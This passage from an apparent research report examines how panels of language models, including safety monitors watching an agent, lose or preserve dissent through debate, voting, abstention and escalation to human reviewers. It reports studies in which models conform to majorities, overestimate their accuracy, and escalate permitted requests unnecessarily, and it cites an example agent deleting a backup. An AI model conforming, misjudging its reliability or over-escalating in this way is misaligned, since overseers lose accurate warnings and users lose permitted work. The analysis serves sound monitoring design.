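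Choi and colleagues also estimated how much debate could gain by keeping its correct answers. In a five-round format where each member saw responses from only some of the others, ordinary debate averaged 71.6% accuracy. When the researchers used the answer key to lock in any correct answer once a member gave it, the average rose to 83.6%. The 12-point gain overstates how much good reasoning the debates lost, because the lock also preserved lucky guesses.

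Without an answer key, the researchers used the majority as a substitute. In one version, members kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, which raised average accuracy to 74.4%. In another, each member had a 30% chance of adopting the majority's answer, which raised it to 75.3%. Both scored lower than a vote without debate, which reached 76.9%. Both would also be poor choices for a safety panel, because they improve average accuracy by protecting the majority's answer, and the second directly overwrites dissent.

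### Protecting dissent until the vote

The simplest protection is to have every member answer before it sees anyone else's answer. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues tested this in *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) with panels of three Llama 3 models. Independent first drafts improved performance by up to 3.3%, and restricting communication between members improved it by up to 7.4%.

For warnings, the panel should also keep those first answers and apply its alarm rule to them. Most debates already produce them, so this requires little more than storage. Discussion could then add a warning but not remove one. False alarms in the first answers would also remain, but a developer can account for them when choosing how many flags should trigger an alarm. A classifier like that of He and colleagues can also recover some correct minority answers from debate logs. Hu and Qu suggest giving reviewers separate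 contexts, or discounting votes that change sharply after a shared message, but they tested neither.

Secret ballots address only the problem of members withholding their disagreement. In the closest test, Mansuri and colleagues published members' private answers, which helped only the model that had been giving different answers in public and in private. This was not a true secret ballot, because the other members could read the answers. The timing of a ballot is likely to matter more than its secrecy, because a ballot after the discussion comes too late for a member that has already internalised the majority's answer. Internalising was the main problem in the reasoning models.

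Telling members to dissent when they disagree has the same limit. The instruction to be honest reduced withholding, but it did not bring the reasoning models below their critical rate. Undoing the pressure afterwards works only partly. In the experiment by Hu and Qu, a follow-up instruction to think independently restored 44% of the changed verdicts of Qwen2.5-7B, the model with enough changed verdicts for a reliable estimate. A reminder of accountability restored 28%, but which of the two restored more varied by dataset.

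In theory, requiring unanimity lets one dissenter block a decision. But in experiments by Kaesberg and colleagues, panels that had to reach consensus needed only 1.42 rounds on average, which suggests that members seldom held out for long. Members were just as agreeable when voting. When they could approve as many answers as they liked, they often approved all of them, and 59% of those votes produced no decision. Consensus did slightly better than voting on knowledge tests, but voting did much better on two of three reasoning tests.

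Fewer rounds give members less time to conform. In the debates where every Qwen member saw all the others, average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five. Kaesberg and colleagues found that accuracy on one benchmark declined slightly as they increased the discussion from one round to ten, although it jumped again at the tenth.

A strict limit on discussion has a drawback when members hold different evidence. In the hiring task, each member could reveal only one note per round, so stopping after one round would have left most notes hidden. A panel could instead share evidence without verdicts. Kaesberg and colleagues designed a prompt that does roughly this, letting members exchange their reasoning but not their final answers. Reasoning often reveals the answer, so a monitor would do better to share only the command it flagged.

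## Reporting and escalating dissent separately from the decision

A panel that keeps each member's first answer can report a disagreement as well as settle it. If a system returns only one output, a lone warning is lost unless it changes that output. The system can instead return its decision with a dissent record that lists which members disagreed, how strongly and why. This preserves the warning even when a majority vote decides the case.

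The table shows five ways to report and escalate dissent separately from the decision when the seven monitors decide by majority vote. In this example, the seventh monitor gave a score of 0.95 because line 40 of the agent's record shows it deleting a backup.

| Form | What the system returns | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | No alarm; scores range from 0.02 to 0.95 | The majority |
| Most alarmed member | No alarm; monitor 7 gave 0.95 | The majority |
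| Minority report | No alarm; monitor 7 objects that line 40 deletes the backup, and no other monitor mentions line 40 | The majority |
| Abstention | No decision, because too few monitors agree | Nobody yet |
| Escalation | The agent's record and the objection, sent to a reviewer | The reviewer |

If the majority's decision stands, the agent's action goes ahead unless somebody reads the dissent in time. Abstention does not guarantee that anyone will read the dissent either. If the agent continues by default after an abstention, it behaves as if the monitors had found nothing, so a developer has to specify what the agent does when they abstain.

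The highest score is the easiest of these to report and, unlike mutual information, does not shrink as more monitors join the majority. But it becomes less informative as the ensemble grows, for the same reason that the any-flag rule raises more false alarms.

### Keeping the reasons

Dissent should come with a written minority report, because a score of 0.95 does not tell a reviewer where to look. The dissenter should write the report before any discussion, because discussions between language models tend to lose details. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) tracked facts and opinions through such discussions and found that the models converged while losing facts essential to the issue. Using different models or giving them different personas did not reliably prevent this. The paper suggests a shared ledger of evidence and explicit tracking of caveats, but leaves both for future work.

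*Preserving Disagreement* (2026) reports more success from mixing models. In simulated policy debates, which have no correct answer, using a different language model for each set of values greatly reduced artificial consensus. Both findings can be true, since models may keep their different opinions and still drop the facts behind them.

*EJAI* (2026), a system for public debate about the environmental effects of data centres, includes disagreement in its output. Two personas receive the same evidence, the second responds to the first, and a "deliberation matrix" sets out their exchange.

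Commercial products have begun to display disagreement too. In February 2026 the AI search company Perplexity launched Model Council, which runs a query on three leading models. According to its Product Hunt launch listing, *Model Council in Perplexity*, a synthesizer then merges the answers and highlights consensus and conflicts. CIOL, a technology news site, adds that the synthesizer resolves conflicts where it can. If it wrongly treats a conflict as resolved, users who read only its account may not see that conflict in either the answer or the list of conflicts. Recording each model's answer unchanged would keep the conflict on record.

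When the members are people, naming the dissenter may discourage dissent, but hiding the name can also cause problems. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people into groups of three seniors and one junior, who was in the minority. In one condition, the junior could privately send objections to an AI system, which paraphrased them and posted them among its own counterarguments. Juniors in that condition took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied.

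### Abstaining when agreement is low

An abstaining panel answers only when enough members agree. Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, describe its performance with three quantities:

accuracy = share of all questions that the panel answers correctly

yield = share of all questions that it answers

trust = accuracy / yield

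They prove that requiring more votes can never raise accuracy or yield, but it can raise trust, because answers with less support are more often wrong. With 50 copies of a Llama 3 model, trust on multiplication problems rose from 61% to 88% as they raised the threshold. When copies of a smaller model read 500 clinical reports to judge how badly a heart valve leaked, trust rose from 70% to 93%.

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) shows how many questions go unanswered when four models from different companies answer independently and the panel gives an answer only if all four agree.

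| Benchmark | Accuracy if it always answers | Accuracy when unanimous | Left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 97.3% | 98.5% | 6.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 95.6% | 99.5% | 15.0% |
| Olympiad problems | 73.4% | 92.5% | 46.6% |
| Graduate science | 36.9% | 76.9% | 86.9% |
| Broad knowledge | 45.8% | 70.2% | 52.0% |

On the 500 problems in MATH-500, the panel withheld 75 answers, of which 20 were wrong and 55 right. Requiring only three of four votes left 5.8% unanswered and still gave 98.5% accuracy.

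Abstention cannot catch errors that every member shares. All four models gave the same wrong answer to 14.3% of the questions on the broad-knowledge benchmark and to six of the 198 science questions. Two of those six were grading mistakes. In the other four, the models shared a habit or an assumption, such as giving an energy per mole when the answer key had it per gram.

Abstention is also an awkward way to preserve a lone warning. If one of seven monitors flags a record and the other six do not, agreement is 86%, so a panel that abstains below 80% would still return "no alarm". The panel would abstain only if it required unanimity, and it would then withhold a decision on almost exactly the records for which the any-flag rule raises an alarm, including the 13% of harmless records in the earlier example.

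### When to hand a case to a person

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring rule that rewards a model for abstaining at the right time. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and abstaining earns nothing. If the model is right with probability p, answering has an expected score of

p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ

so it should answer only when p is greater than τ. At τ = 0.85, a wrong answer loses 0.85 and a correct one earns just 0.15.

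DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the threshold from costs. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of an error, while escalating costs one review. An agent should therefore escalate when

p < 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error)

In the example with a million records, about 8% of the seventh monitor's lone warnings were true, so answering "no alarm" in those cases would be right about 92% of the time. Escalating such a warning is worthwhile if missing a true one costs more than about 12 times as much as reviewing a warning.

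This assumes the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer recognises only half of the real harms, each review prevents half as much damage, and a miss has to be 24 times as bad as a review for the review to be worthwhile. So how carefully reviewers read what they receive matters as much as the threshold.

Language models do not apply this rule consistently. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to make predictions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. Each model received a hint stating how accurate a simple prediction would be, made its own prediction, and then chose to act on it or escalate. A model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which it escalates half the time.

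GPT-5-mini's threshold was 53%, as if an error were about twice as bad as a review. Llama 4 Maverick's was 92%, as if an error were 12.5 times as bad. Two other models had estimated thresholds above 100%, so they tended to escalate even when the hint was highly accurate. Thresholds did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger of two Qwen3.5 models had a threshold of 81% and the smaller 56%, but GPT-5-mini's was far below the 91% of the smaller GPT-5-nano.

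Without the hint, the models had to rely on their own estimates of their accuracy, which were too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct two of the models. They weighted an error four times as heavily as a review, so the right threshold was 75%. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating.

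| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stating the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked better. After training on examples that calculated the expected cost step by step, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly almost every time, even on a kind of task it had not trained on. But when the researchers removed the hint, the model made up an accuracy figure, and its score at this cost ratio fell to between 48% and 68%. The training had taught it the arithmetic, which ordinary software can already do. The hard part of monitoring for rare harms is knowing the accuracy, which can come only from a record of investigated cases.

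### When a language model weighs the dissent

In many systems, a language model called the final responder reads the members' views and makes the final decision. In *DiscernBench*, Sheshanarayana and Magar (2026) tested how this model treats a lone dissenter. They adapted 600 scenarios from incident reports and case studies in fields such as aviation and emergency management. They worded the request in each scenario four ways (neutral, urgent, invoking authority and appealing to teamwork), which made 2,400 cases.

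The agent has to comply, refuse or escalate, and each is the right answer in a third of the cases. In one scenario, a chief pilot assigns a night passenger flight to a pilot who lacks the required night training on that type of aircraft. The pilot should refuse, because seeing the problem doesn't require anyone else's approval or knowledge.

Eight models each worked in three set-ups. In the first, one agent decided alone. In the second, one specialist considered policy, hidden harm and the need for oversight, then advised a final responder. In the third, three specialists each covered one of these concerns and could revise their views if they disagreed, before a final responder decided. The table shows averages across the models.

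| | Single agent | One specialist | Three specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.13% | 59.93% | 55.48% |
| Unnecessary escalation | 3.79% | 15.75% | 28.27% |
| Decisions to comply that were correct | 64.2% | 79.1% | 83.6% |
| Same decision for all four wordings | 83.9% | 82.0% | 72.6% |

Unnecessary escalation is the share of cases the agent escalated among those it should have settled itself. The specialists made the systems safer in one respect, because decisions to comply were more often correct. But one specialist covering all three concerns achieved most of that improvement with little more than half the unnecessary escalation. The task was much easier for people, and the majority answer of three human annotators was right 96% of the time, with unnecessary escalation of 0.5%.

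Sheshanarayana and Magar call the outsized influence of one specialist "Minority-Signal Override". The next table shows how often each final responder followed a recommendation that only one specialist had made.

| Final responder | Lone "escalate" | Lone "comply" | Lone "refuse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.7% | 0.7% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.2% | 0.0% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.6% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
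| Mistral Small | 69.8% | 0.2% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | 42.4% | 0.0% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.4% | 29.2% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.4% | 5.2% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0% | 80.5% | 4.6% |

With Mistral Small, a single specialist's vote to escalate usually decided the outcome, but with Llama 3.2 3B it never did, and a lone vote to comply usually won. Mistral Small and Qwen2.5-32B responded most to the oversight specialist, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Phi-4 responded most to the specialist looking for hidden harm.

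Following the dissenter was often a mistake. Seven models followed a lone call to escalate at least once, and between 47% and 89% of those escalations were wrong, depending on the model. In one case, a security analyst asked a librarian to find government reports. Two specialists recommended complying, but the oversight specialist recommended escalating because the subject might require higher approval. Qwen2.5-32B escalated, despite instructions not to do so merely because the specialists disagreed.

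A plain majority vote among the specialists reduced unnecessary escalation to an average of 14.7%, excluding cases without a majority. Most models also made more correct decisions with the vote. However, in a separate comparison limited to disagreements, all eight final responders did better than the majority, most by less than 13 percentage points. The evidence that voting reduces unnecessary escalation is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves decisions.

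Sheshanarayana and Magar caution that all three specialists were looking for risks, so the results apply to this design, not to deliberation in general. Removing the oversight specialist cut Phi-4's unnecessary escalation from 41.9% to 22.7% and raised its accuracy from 59.9% to 66.6%. Sheshanarayana and Magar also ran each combination only once, and none of the eight models is among today's strongest.

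In the medical panels that Zhu and colleagues audited, the more common error was to drop a correct minority view. Whether a final responder favors the majority or the minority, it applies an aggregation rule that no developer wrote down. A safer design uses a fixed rule to make the decision and stores the dissent separately, so the decision cannot overwrite it.

### When reviewers stop reading

The main objection to reporting every dissent is that people stop reading the reports. The single agents in *DiscernBench* would send a supervisor 379 out of 10,000 requests that an agent should settle on its own, and the systems with three specialists would send 2,827.

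Hospitals have long had this problem, which they call alert fatigue. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) cite earlier research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of the alerts from their software. They studied 112 clinicians in and around New York who received about 1.27 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

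If more reminders cause the lower acceptance rate, sending more of them eventually reduces the total number accepted. Three reminders per visit would lead to 3 × 0.7² = 1.47 times as many acceptances as one, but seven would lead to only 7 × 0.7⁶ = 0.82 times as many. The study cannot establish causation because it compared clinicians rather than varying the number of reminders. It also found that responses to new reminders did not decline over time, which suggests that volume and repetition do more harm than familiarity.

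Hospital patient monitoring has similar problems. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from monitoring devices. The alerts had mostly negative effects in 30 of them. Some staff ignored alarms or switched them off.

#### Ranking by severity

One response is to make the most serious warnings stand out. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes Paterno and colleagues' comparison of drug-interaction alerts at two hospitals. Clinicians accepted all of the most severe alerts at the hospital whose software ranked alerts by severity, but only 34% of them at the other. The 100% rate may mean that clinicians could not override those alerts.

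A ranking of warnings has to consider how likely each one is to be true as well as how bad the harm would be. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers at one hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts labelled very severe. Many of these overrides were probably right, because pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One combination of drugs caused about half of all the alerts. A 5% chance of losing a company's only backup may deserve attention before a 60% chance of a formatting error.

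*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, another 2026 review, notes that only single-site studies have shown that it is feasible to use severity tiers, ask clinicians to justify overrides, or use software that learns which alerts to suppress. Learned suppression would be risky for lone warnings, because software that copies reviewers' habits would learn to hide true warnings that they tend to dismiss.

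#### A fixed budget and a record for each member

Another reply is to decide in advance how many dissents people can read carefully and send only that many. The system then needs a way to choose which ones to send, and each member's record of past warnings can help.

*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) gives some evidence that reliability estimates help identify correct minority answers. Its method estimates each model's reliability without an answer key. On questions where the right answer had minority support, the method chose it 55.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% for majority voting. But an average of 2.4 models supported the right answer on those questions, so the result is weaker evidence for cases with a lone dissenter.

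Suppose reviewers can read 100 warnings a month. One monitor sends 100 lone warnings, and its record suggests 59% are true. Another sends 1,000, of which about 5% are true. Reviewers would find about ten true warnings if they read 100 chosen at random from the combined 1,100, and about 59 if they read only those from the more reliable monitor.

That policy would leave about 50 true warnings from the other monitor unread every month, and nobody would notice if its accuracy improved. Reserving 20 of the 100 reviews for a random sample of that monitor's warnings would reduce the true warnings found from 59 to about 48, but would keep the record of its accuracy up to date. Limiting each monitor's share of the queue would also stop a faulty or compromised monitor from using up all the reviews.
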